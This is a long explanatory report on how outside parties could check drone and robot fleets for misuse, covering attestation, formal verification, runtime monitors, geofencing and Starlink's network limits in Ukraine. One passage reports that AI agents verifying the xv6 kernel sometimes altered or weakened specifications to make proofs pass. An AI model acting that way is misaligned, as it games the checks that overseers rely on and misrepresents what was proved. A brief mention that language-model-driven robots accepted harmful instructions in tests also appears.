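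ERASMUS has a device measure its memory in advance and store the result. Carpent and colleagues tested it on a development board with a 1 GHz processor. Collecting a stored result took 0.015 milliseconds of the device's time, while measuring 10 megabytes of memory on demand took 285.6 milliseconds. The measurement takes about as long under ERASMUS, but the device does it before the checker asks for the result. For an 8 MHz device, they put the time to measure 10 kilobytes at 7 seconds. Even 285.6 milliseconds is a long interruption for a flight controller, which adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second, so a drone would need to measure itself on the ground or use a separate processor. Carpent and colleagues discuss using ERASMUS across a moving fleet but did not test it on one.

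These designs were mostly meant to help an operator find machines that an intruder has infected, and they suit an outside checker less well. SEDA relies on an honest operator to certify the approved software, so an owner who wanted to retask the fleet could certify something else. PADS, in the version that Ambrosin and colleagues tested, gives every device the same secret key. In ERASMUS, the device and the verifier normally share a key, so the verifier could forge any report it holds, and the report would be weak evidence to a court or a foreign government. Digital signatures avoid this problem but require more computation.

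### Attesting what the software does as it runs

A matching hash shows that the right instructions are in memory. A flaw may still let an attacker run those instructions in an order the programmers never intended, without changing the stored file. Control-flow attestation is meant to detect this.

The best-known early design is C-FLAT, from 2016. A program consists of short sequences of instructions joined by jumps. As the program runs, C-FLAT adds each jump to a running hash, much as measured boot adds each stage to a register, and signs the final value. The verifier works out beforehand which values the permitted paths can produce. Loops need special treatment, because otherwise going round a loop five times would give a different hash from going round it six times, even when both are proper behaviour. A large program has an enormous number of permitted paths, so the method works best on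 small, critical pieces of code.

DIAT, from 2019, applies the idea to data that machines send one another. If one drone reports its position to another, the second drone needs evidence that the software that produced the position behaved properly and that nobody changed the message on the way. DIAT divides a drone's software into small modules, attests only the ones that handled the data, and includes that evidence in the message. Its designers implemented it on a drone flight controller and simulated larger groups. SADAN, which builds on DIAT, was the only one of the 40 fleet schemes in the review by Ahmadi and colleagues to cover control flow.

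Newer designs extend the technique to more kinds of hardware. *ENOLA* (2025) is for microcontrollers, the small processors that run many flight controllers. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards attesting programs that run partly on a graphics processor, which some drones carry for vision.

None of this would stop the drone with the unlicensed mission. The flight software reads a destination and steers the drone there, following the same permitted paths through its code whether the destination is a customer's garden or somewhere the drone should not be. DIAT could help show that a position report was genuine, but not that the drone had a good reason to be there.

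### What recent drone research adds

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a program on the drone that checks incoming MAVLink messages for harmful commands that otherwise look valid. MAVLink is a common set of messages between drones and ground stations, used by both ArduPilot and PX4. The program detected the attacks in all three of the paper's case studies, which involved badly set limits, commands sent in the wrong circumstances and misuse of the drone's resources.

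The test used emulated hardware. The checker added about 14 megabytes of memory use and 0.25 milliseconds of delay with either autopilot, and the delay was too small to distinguish from normal variation in the measurements. Isolating the flight software from the network added more overhead, particularly for PX4, where the delay rose from about 1 millisecond to nearly 7.

*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) also checks messages as they arrive, and its test is more relevant to missions because a simulated ground station uploaded a 100-waypoint mission to each autopilot. The checks added a delay that was small in absolute terms but large relative to the unchecked system, partly because both ends ran on one computer, so there was almost no delay to begin with. The added delay would matter less on a real radio link, which typically has a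 delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds.

The two papers use the word "attestation", but their checkers guard the drone and do not by themselves give an outsider signed evidence. The checkers can reject a malformed or dangerous command, but they would need a rule against a specific place to reject a well-formed mission there.

*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes judging drones by their behaviour. A swarm manager mixes small test tasks, such as a quick flight to a given point, with real work and updates its estimate of whether each drone is legitimate. Neighbouring drones add their own assessments, in case a hostile drone behaves well during its tests. This could reveal a drone that an intruder controls, but it gives no protection if the company running the swarm manager retasks the fleet itself. Ordinary behaviour today is also weak evidence about whether a drone has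 a function that somebody plans to use once, months from now.

### The time between check and use

A drone can pass a software check in the morning and run different software by noon. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, so the relying party can only decide how old a result it will accept. They describe two arrangements that affect the result's age. A drone may obtain a signed verdict and show it to several relying parties, like a passport, which is convenient, but the verdict may be old by the time it is shown. Or each relying party may send the drone's evidence to the verifier when it needs an answer, like an employer running a background check.

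ESAU narrows the gap by combining attestation with connection setup. The device's TPM releases a secret only if the registers match their approved values, and the device needs that secret to calculate the session key. A device that started with altered software therefore can't complete the connection. The owner must also authorise access to devices, so a dishonest administrator at the cloud service cannot get in alone. Hsu and colleagues built and simulated the design for connected devices in general. For the delivery fleet, it could limit what the maker's cloud can do, but it gives the owner more control. It can also miss changes made after start-up, because altering software that is already running need not change the registers.

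### Physical access and added computers

Attestation schemes commonly assume that nobody tampers with the device itself. That is reasonable if the attacker is a distant intruder, but not if it is the owner, who has all 1,000 drones in its depots, along with tools and as much time as it likes. Asokan and colleagues list drones among the machines that may be impossible to secure physically. In SEDA, someone who extracts the keys from one device can forge its result and those of every device below it in the tree.

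One proposed defence is to notice when a device disappears, since taking it apart takes time. But delivery drones spend hours switched off or under repair, so a disappearance would be weak evidence of tampering. Tamper-resistant chips make extracting a device's secrets harder and more expensive, but researchers have defeated the attestation hardware in some commercial processors.

The owner may not need to touch the protected chip to retask a drone, because attestation covers only the parts it was designed to cover. Birkholz and colleagues explain how a machine with several computers can report on all of them. Each computer produces its own evidence, and a lead computer gathers it and sends it to the verifier. But a companion computer that can't produce evidence adds nothing to the report, even if it steers the drone, and neither does a new device bolted underneath.

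### Who vouches for the keys and the software

A signature is convincing only if the checker knows that the key belongs to a real drone and stays inside its protected hardware. Usually the maker certifies this when it builds the drone. A dishonest maker, or one under government orders, could certify a key while keeping a copy elsewhere, then use the copy to forge perfect evidence that a drone is running approved software when it isn't. This is the most serious weakness of attestation for an outside checker worried about the maker.

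Buying the security chip from an independent company helps because that company can vouch for the key, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements. If the drone maker wrote the first program that runs, a genuine chip could sign false measurements. A laboratory would need to examine that program and the wiring around the chip, and then have some reason to believe that the other 999 drones were built the same way.

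The verifier also needs reference values for every approved release, model and regional variant, with new ones supplied before each update reaches the fleet. Otherwise it will reject drones running approved software, and the company will soon start ignoring its warnings. A common format would make this easier, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has been working on one called the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest. It was still a draft in early 2026, according to the task force's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* listing.

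Makers have good reason to hesitate before publishing reference values. Birkholz and colleagues warn that these values may help attackers understand a system's defences, and that attestation evidence can reveal which machines run a weak version of the firmware. They recommend taking care to keep such information confidential. A maker could share the values privately with a regulator, but then customers and foreign governments would have to trust the regulator's verdict.

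### Whether anyone can do this now

There appears to be no public example of an outside checker attesting a commercial drone or delivery-robot fleet. Private arrangements may exist, particularly for government customers, but the public could not check them. Surveys of drone security describe attestation as a promising defence more than an established practice. Shrestha and colleagues list remote attestation among the available protections and say that PADS could work in drone swarms. Sharifi and colleagues say the keys and verifiers are hard to manage at scale and leave fleet attestation to future research.

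Phones and cloud servers already use attestation routinely, so the basic technique is not the obstacle. To check the 1,000 delivery drones this way, the FAA would need each one to have protected hardware that measures every computer able to steer it. Someone the FAA trusts would have to vouch for the keys, the maker would have to supply current reference values, and the company would have to let the FAA's verifier reach the drones. A fleet built on PX4 or ArduPilot could come closer than most to meeting these requirements, because a checker could calculate the reference values from public source code and an independent chip company could vouch for the keys. The owner would still have to agree to the checks and could choose the missions.

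## Can software be proved unable to do harm?

Attestation can confirm that a drone is running approved software, but somebody still has to decide whether that software deserves approval. Testers can try only some of the situations a drone might meet. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification, even in cases nobody thought to test. Engineers can use it to show that software will never do certain exactly described things, such as exceed a set speed, but "harm" is much harder to describe exactly.

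### What a proof covers

Suppose a drone's software limits its forward speed to 15 metres per second with one line:

speed = the smaller of (requested speed, 15)

The specification is that the speed never exceeds 15, and the proof has two cases. If the request is 15 or less, the drone flies at the requested speed, which is within the limit. If the request is more than 15, the drone flies at 15. Every possible request falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers them all without testing each one.

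The proof is correct, but the specification sets no lower limit on the requested velocity. A request of −50 is less than 15, so the drone could fly backwards at 50 metres per second without breaking the rule.

Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check by eye, so engineers use a proof checker, a program such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, to confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system writing a proof produces nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The FAA could likewise run a maker's proof through the checker itself, without trusting the maker or whoever wrote the proof, but it would have to read the specification carefully.

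### DARPA's hardened quadcopter and helicopter

The best-known use of these methods on aircraft is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the 2010s. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its two aircraft, a commercial quadcopter called the ArduCopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. DARPA gave a Red Team of professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by developers of the programme's software, reports that the team took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

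Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) puts the rewritten part at about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. Much of it was in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors but doesn't guarantee that a program does its job correctly. The team proved three properties of the whole drone:

- It never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.
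- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on any well-formed message with valid credentials that reaches it.

The Red Team spent another six weeks on the rebuilt drone and could not break in. The guarantee that the drone acts on valid messages is useful to any operator, but it is also a risk when a fleet's owner might misuse the fleet, because the drone will provably follow commands from whoever holds the credentials, wherever they send it.

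In the next phase the researchers added ordinary, unproved camera software and relied on seL4 to contain it. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that its 10,000 lines of code match their specification, and that no program running on it can alter data without permission. This time the Red Team started with full control of the section that held the camera software. It destroyed that software during a flight but could not escape the section or disrupt the flight.

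In February 2017 the helicopter, which by then also had a verified geofence, flew itself around hills in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus introduced during maintenance attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. The test fairly imitated a dishonest parts supplier and a disloyal mechanic, threats that most security measures don't try to counter. It still required trust in Boeing, whose engineers did most of the rebuilding.

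The quadcopter also survived an open challenge at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, in August 2021, as Gernot (2021) told the seL4 mailing list. In 2025 DARPA wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system. It also wrote that such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it", which overstates what a proof can show. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, warned that a proof applies only if its assumptions hold and may guarantee less than people need. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and its original threat model excluded attackers with physical access. The seL4 developers add that the argument connecting the separate proofs to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal.

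### How the cost has changed

seL4 took two person-years to design and write, and 11 more to prove correct. The team spent another nine on research and tools. The proof ran to 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of the kernel. Few makers of delivery drones would have paid for that, least of all for software they meant to change several times a year.

AI systems can now write most of such a proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic, an AI company, and Theorem, a verification firm, used Anthropic's Claude models to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made software that other programs use. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, and *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*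 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned tests at 239 entry points into statements to prove. For each statement to be true, the program must finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't show that a library gives the right answers, so a library that decoded every picture wrongly could still pass.

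Drone software does many things at once, so a closer comparison is xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6's 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, including the time to build their method. The work uncovered 11 bugs. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it was much harder than writing the code and proof together, and xv6 was not designed with a proof in mind.

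Two details of the xv6 project are promising for fleets that receive updates. Whenever the researchers changed and recompiled the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. The theorem also covers the exact bytes of the compiled software, so a checker does not have to trust the compiler and could use attestation to confirm that a machine is running the proved version.

The xv6 theorem is weaker than seL4's in some ways. It doesn't show that one program cannot read another's data. It also limits what the system may do without requiring it to do anything, so a flight controller that froze in mid-air could satisfy a theorem of that kind. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar whole-program proof for x86, the chip family in most PCs, but small flight controllers mostly use Arm chips. No large maker of civilian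 drones is publicly known to offer a proof of its complete flight software.

As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say this has already happened. They work for a company that sells verification, but the xv6 project supports their claim. Early in that project, AI agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, or weakened it until it guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers then kept specifications in separate files that the agents were told not to change. A manufacturer with something to hide could deliberately weaken a specification, and the proof checker would accept the resulting proof.

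The software that runs a proved program can also fail. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software that Lean supplies to run it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so a buyer who sees the phrase should ask to see the theorem that was proved.

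A proof of memory safety would block many of the ways an intruder could break into the fleet of 1,000 delivery drones. It would do little to stop the maker from hiding a harmful function in the software, because such a function can be free of memory errors.

### Overriding a controller that nobody has proved

Some software is too large to prove, or comes from machine learning and has no readable rules. Runtime assurance leaves such software unproved and places a small, verified monitor between it and the motors. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a filter that lets safe commands through and modifies unsafe ones. In a design called Simplex, the monitor instead hands control to a simple backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup can be less capable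 than the main controller as long as it keeps the machine safe. For a drone, that might mean hovering or landing.

The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Suppose a drone has a ceiling of 120 metres and is climbing at 6 metres per second. It can reduce its climb by 3 metres per second every second, and the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to respond. The height it needs to stop climbing is:

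6 × 0.2 + 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 7.2 metres

The monitor must therefore take over by 112.8 metres. Engineers can prove that the code does this sum correctly and acts on it, but keeping the drone below its ceiling also depends on the figures used in the sum. A faulty height sensor or a strong updraught could cause the drone to exceed its ceiling even if the proof contains no error.

A control barrier function gives a smoother result by limiting how quickly the machine may use up its remaining margin. A simplified rule for the same drone would be:

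climb rate ≤ 0.5 × (120 − height)

The drone's maximum permitted climb rate falls from 5 metres per second at an altitude of 110 metres to 1 at 118 metres and zero at 120 metres. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of this approach on an F-16 fighter jet. The system kept a human pilot within limits on acceleration, altitude and position. It changed the pilot's commands only when they were unsafe, and then as little as possible.

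The F-16 tests matter for retasking because the system overrode a person. A monitor on a delivery drone could enforce the same limits against an intruder, a faulty program or the owner, if none of them can replace the monitor or change its limits. In HACMS, seL4 protected the geofence from other software on the aircraft, but nothing on board could stop the manufacturer from signing a new release without the geofence.

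NASA has flown verified monitors on drones at its Langley Research Center. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes one that warned of dangerous flight mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. It raised an alert but did not take control. The case for flying it rested on a proof that its code was correct and on random tests for crashes and excessive use of time or memory.

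The standards body ASTM International covers runtime assurance in F3269, which it first published for drones in 2017 and extended to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes how a trusted monitor and recovery function can keep a complex function within set limits when the complex function would be impractical to certify by itself. A regulator then has a much smaller piece of software to examine, though the regulator and the maker still have to choose the limits.

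Those limits mostly concern the vehicle's immediate safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether a high-level command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. This check does not cover whether the mission itself is good.

### Why a proof cannot cover purpose

The difficulty with proving software harmless comes from a short argument:

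1. A proof needs a specification that the program can satisfy using the information it has.
2. Limits on position, speed and memory use can meet that condition, because the machine can measure or calculate all three.
3. Whether a flight does harm depends on what is below the drone, what it carries and why somebody sent it.
4. The drone has only part of that information, and usually none about why.

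A proof can therefore cover the limits but not the purpose.

The third and fourth steps need some qualification, because the drone can get more information about some things than others. Maps and cameras provide some information about what is below. But software that recognises people in pictures is normally a learned model, and nobody has an exact definition of how a person looks to a camera, so engineers can measure its error rate but can't prove that it always works. The drone can weigh its parcel, but the weight doesn't show whether the parcel contains medicine or something else. The reason for the flight may be known only to the sender.

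A drone filming a mountain biker finds the rider with its camera, predicts the rider's path and stays eight metres behind. A drone following a rider so that someone waiting further along can attack them may receive the same kind of pictures and make exactly the same movements. A program that gets the same inputs in the same state will give the same outputs, so no specification can allow the filming and forbid the ambush without other information that distinguishes them.

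Limits still help in some versions of this case. If the plan is to fly the drone into the rider, a minimum distance of five metres would prevent it, as long as the drone detects the rider reliably. More information can also help. PX4 has a mode that follows a device broadcasting its own position, and a maker could prove that a drone follows only a device paired with it. This would prevent much unwanted following, but it would also stop a search team from tracking a lost walker. Pairing would show that the device was there, but not that the person carrying it had agreed to be followed.

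Courts can decide why people acted because they work afterwards, with messages, purchases and testimony. A drone's software can't make the same judgment because it doesn't have that evidence when it acts.

The argument is less damaging for machines with narrow jobs. A pavement robot that cannot exceed walking pace or leave a few approved streets can do little harm, and those limits are fairly easy to specify. A general-purpose humanoid robot is much harder to restrict this way, because the movements it uses to cut vegetables can also injure someone. Tighter limits would make it safer but would also prevent it from doing much of the work that people bought it to do.

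### Robots steered by learned and language models

Some newer robots take instructions in ordinary language. A learned model turns a request such as "clear the table", together with camera images, into movements. Nobody writes out the rules for doing this. Such a model can take purpose into account to some extent, because it can refuse a request that sounds dangerous. But its only information comes from the user's words and the robot's sensors, and nobody knows how to prove that it will refuse harmful requests.

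Makers publish safeguards of different kinds. In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a research system that used language models to choose tasks for a group of robots. The model was given a "robot constitution", which included rules against tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. Engineers could specify and verify the force limit, but they could only test whether the model followed the constitution. In published tests, robots controlled by language models have accepted harmful instructions.

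Other safeguards are promises. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies, including China's Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots and to review customers' intended uses when possible. Such a review can take purpose into account, unlike a force limit. But the customer may lie, and a second-hand buyer may never speak to the maker.

Runtime assurance can limit the damage when a model accepts something it shouldn't. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites RusTReach, which combines a learned navigation system with a monitor that continually calculates where the vehicle could end up. The learned system proposes movements, and the monitor allows or blocks them. An outside laboratory could examine such a monitor once and reuse much of the work for later versions, but its tests of a model's refusals would go out of date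 whenever the maker retrained the model. If the model ran in the maker's cloud, attestation of the robot alone would not reveal the retraining.

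## Does geofencing stop machines from going where they should not?

Geofencing can prevent many accidental entries into forbidden areas, but it is much weaker against an owner who means to enter one. The drone maker DJI has also replaced its enforced fences with warnings in nearly every country. A fence's value therefore depends on who sets it and who can remove it.

### How a fence works

A geofence needs a position, a map of zones and a rule. The drone normally gets its position from satellite navigation, several times a second. The map gives each zone's boundary, its range of heights and sometimes the hours when it applies. If a zone is a circle, the software compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. For an irregular shape, it can draw an imaginary line outwards from the drone and count how many times the line crosses the boundary; the drone is inside if the count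 is odd.

An advisory geofence warns the pilot, who can carry on, while an enforced one keeps the drone from taking off inside the zone or stops it before it enters.

Like the height monitor in the earlier example, an enforced fence has to act before the drone reaches the limit, and it must also allow for error in the drone's position. Suppose one of the 1,000 delivery drones is flying towards an airport at 20 metres per second. Its position may be wrong by 5 metres, it needs half a second to respond, and it can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

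5 + 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 65 metres

The drone must therefore start reacting 65 metres from the boundary, or further away in a tailwind.

Most fences keep machines out of listed places, but a fence can also confine a machine to one area, which is much more restrictive. If the delivery drones could fly only over the city named in the company's licence, a second-hand buyer abroad could not use them until somebody changed the fence.

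A limit can also come from a network that the machine depends on. A mobile or satellite company can refuse to carry a drone's signals if the drone is in the wrong place, moving too fast or not registered. The owner can't remove that limit by changing the drone's software, because the company enforces it outside the drone.

### DJI's zones and their removal

DJI voluntarily introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules. In January 2015, after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn, the company added a zone over central Washington. That November it announced a more flexible system, which Fortune (2015) described. The drone compared its satellite position with a map, warned the user near a restricted area and would not fly into it. Users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some zones.

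In 2017, with little publicity, DJI extended its no-fly zones over much of Iraq and parts of Syria, where the Islamic State group was using small commercial drones as weapons. The episode shows that a maker can restrict machines on another continent long after selling them. There is no good public evidence of how many attacks the zones prevented.

DJI began replacing enforced zones with warnings in January 2024, in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. The change reached the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI said its apps would show official FAA data and former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot gets an alert but keeps control. On 17 November 2025 the company started extending this to all remaining international markets. DJI (2025) also said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026, because no zones would still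 be locked.

In a second statement, DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in the decade since the company introduced it. DJI's zones also didn't always match the FAA's. A pilot who got instant permission from the FAA to fly near an airport might still have to apply to DJI and wait for somebody to review the request. The company said such delays were especially serious for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. It denied that American politics influenced the decision.

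The complaint about delays is a good one, because a private company was in effect overruling the aviation authority. DJI's claim that the system had "always been an educational" tool is harder to accept, because the system was meant to block flights as well as inform pilots. According to Fortune, DJI said in 2015 that its drones would by default "not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations.

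Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget also raised the problem of drones under 250 grams, which DJI's zones had covered. US hobbyists can fly drones that light without registering them or using Remote ID, the radio broadcast of identity and position that regulators preferred to geofencing. After the change, neither DJI's geofencing nor the Remote ID requirement applied to those flights.

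### Whether incursions rose

Neither side published figures that settle the matter. DJI said there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but its statement included no data. Schulman's posts, as Engadget quotes them, included none either.

Germany was among the first countries to lose the enforced zones, so its figures allow a rough comparison. DFS, the company that runs German air traffic control, counted 99 drone disruptions at airports in the first eight months of 2023, 113 in the same months of 2024 and 144 in the same months of 2025. The rise is consistent with Schulman's warning but is weak evidence for it. Witnesses can seldom tell who made a drone they see near a runway, and they sometimes mistake other lights for drones. There were also more drones in use, and suspected foreign surveillance flights had made people more watchful. A better study would compare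 DJI drones with other makes at the same airports, before and after the change.

The best-known American collision of that period happened on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI removed its US zones, when a DJI Mini hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace. Hunterbrook, in *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, cites the trade site DroneXL's explanation that the fence could enforce a new temporary zone only if the drone had an internet connection before take-off to fetch it. The collision shows that the old system could miss a new zone in an emergency, when a fence would have been most useful. It isn't evidence that removing the zones caused harm, because DJI hadn't yet removed them.

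### What the law requires

European Union law requires drones in the main consumer and light commercial classes to have "geo-awareness", which warns the pilot rather than stopping the drone. Under the text published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the drone must be able to load and update zone data without corrupting it, and must warn the pilot of a possible breach. Under EASA's amending text, it must also warn the pilot when its positioning is too poor for the function to work. Automatic geofencing is optional, and under a draft of the matching technical standard listed by GlobalSpec, a maker who adds it must still provide the warnings.

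Drones in class C6, which are meant for some flights beyond the pilot's sight, are an exception. They must be able to stay inside a volume of airspace that the operator programs. This fence is enforced, but because the operator draws it, it protects more against a drone that strays than against an operator with bad intentions.

After drones disrupted several European airports in 2025, the European Commission promised in its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) to assess the technical conditions for future geofencing. It also raised the possibility of requiring geo-awareness on all drones above 100 grams. The Commission hopes geofencing could stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas, a realistic but modest aim. In June, EASA circulated draft amendments that would require registration, pilot training and Remote ID for nearly every camera drone,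 according to DroneXL (2026). These were still proposals in September, according to *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026).

Britain inherited the EU's approach and now applies its own version. British class marks for new drones came into use on 1 January 2026, and their design rules also rely on warning the pilot.

The United States does not generally require drones to have a geofence. Pilots need permission to enter controlled airspace and can face penalties if they fly without it, but the drone doesn't have to stop them. In June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to publish flight restrictions in a form that drone navigation and geofencing systems can use. The order makes it easier for manufacturers to build accurate geofences but doesn't require them to do so.

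China is the main exception. A compulsory national standard in force since June 2024 requires many smaller civilian drones to have an "electronic fence". Another, in force since May 2026, covers registering and activating a drone under its owner's real name before it flies. DJI's November 2025 announcement covered "international markets" and did not mention mainland China. DJI can therefore treat fences as advice abroad but must build them into its products at home. This suggests that the obstacle to enforced fences elsewhere is more legal and commercial than technical.

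### A limit in the network

In 2026 SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, restricted military drones in the war in Ukraine by cutting their connections. A civilian fleet that needs a mobile or satellite connection depends on its network provider in the same way.

Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to drones in late 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that the terminals made cheap drones harder to jam and let operators control them in real time at much longer range. In January 2026, Russian drones struck vehicles on a major highway far behind the front.

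Around the end of January, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX stopped Starlink terminals over Ukraine from working above a certain speed. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports a limit of 90 kilometres per hour, while Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* reports 75, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry's news service. A speed limit is quick to apply, but it affects everyone who moves fast, including Ukraine's own forces.

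The second step was a whitelist. Only registered terminals would keep working in Ukraine, the country's Ministry of Defence explained in *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. Civilians could register at a local government office, businesses online, and the armed forces through a separate secure channel. By 5 February the first registered terminals were working, and the ministry said Russian ones had lost service. According to the ministry's *Starlink terminals on the whitelist remain operational*, the list was updated only once a day at that stage, so a legitimate user might have to wait for a connection.

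The whitelist seems to have worked, at least for a while. The War Zone, in *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*, described "massive communications gaps" on the Russian side. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit supply lines at long range. It based this partly on Ukrainian officers' reports of fewer drone strikes in the Zaporizhia area, and partly on the fact that Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, stopped giving locations for its strikes after 4 February. Ukrainian officers have an interest in reporting success, and Rubikon may have had other reasons for withholding locations. One officer also reported that Russia was dropping more glide bombs in the same area. The institute expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate some of what it had lost.

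In October the same kind of limit affected Ukrainian drone pilots, who were using Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted service for governments. On 14 October a Ukrainian communications specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, reported that terminals on drones now worked only up to 160 kilometres per hour. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes his complaint that the armed forces had no warning and that the change disrupted several missions.

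Ten days later Ukraine's defence minister told Radio Free Europe that normal speeds had returned (RFE/RL, *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*). Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had first said that the US government decided such limits. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports that he then wrote "We simply enforced our terms" and said the company had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops used for drone strikes.

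In November Ukrainian officials said the speed cap was back. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports that one official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, and that SpaceX answered, "There has been no change". Two soldiers confirmed the limit to Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. President Zelensky said interceptor drones lost their connection above that speed and so could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones, which were hitting electrical substations. SpaceX blamed a technical problem, but Zelensky rejected that explanation. The US government made no public comment.

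The two episodes show that a network limit can be strong while depending little on the machine. SpaceX did not build the drones, sell them or hold their signing keys, yet it could make them much less useful within hours. But a speed limit applies equally to a drone attacking a substation and one defending it. The whitelist was a better way to separate the two because it was based on who owned each terminal, though it could not control what a registered owner did.

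A network limit is also hard for outsiders to verify. Ukrainian pilots could fly at different speeds and record when the connection dropped, which is fairly good evidence that a limit exists. But they couldn't tell from those records whether SpaceX, the Pentagon or a fault was responsible. A delivery company whose drones lost their mobile connection one morning would also struggle to identify the cause.

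### What a fence leaves open

A fence on the machine depends on an accurate position and an accurate map. Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and tall buildings or radio interference can make a position wrong or unavailable. The designer must then choose between stopping the drone, which may be dangerous over a busy road, and letting it continue without a working fence. Maps also go out of date, as the Los Angeles collision showed.

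An enforced fence restrains an owner only if the owner can't change the software or the map. Closed, signed firmware helps, though people have defeated the geofences on some commercial drones. PX4 and ArduPilot both include fences, but the owner draws the boundary and chooses what the drone does on reaching it. This makes the fence a useful safety feature for careful operators, but it doesn't stop dishonest ones. *In compliance with the new European regulations*, a post on PX4's forum, raised this concern because European law calls for zone data that can be updated, while owners of open autopilots were setting their fences by hand.

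Geofencing's largest gap is that it doesn't prevent misuse inside the permitted area. The 1,000 delivery drones have to fly over homes, schools and crowded streets to reach customers, so even a perfect fence around every airport and military base would leave the whole service area open to a harmful mission. Smaller permitted areas would reduce the risk, but the drones would still have to approach houses to make deliveries.

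### What an outside checker can test

Geofencing is easier to test than most of the protections in a drone. A laboratory can draw a test zone on its own field, load it into the drone, and see whether the drone warns the pilot or stops, and how far from the boundary it does so. The laboratory doesn't need the source code, but the drone must accept the test map.

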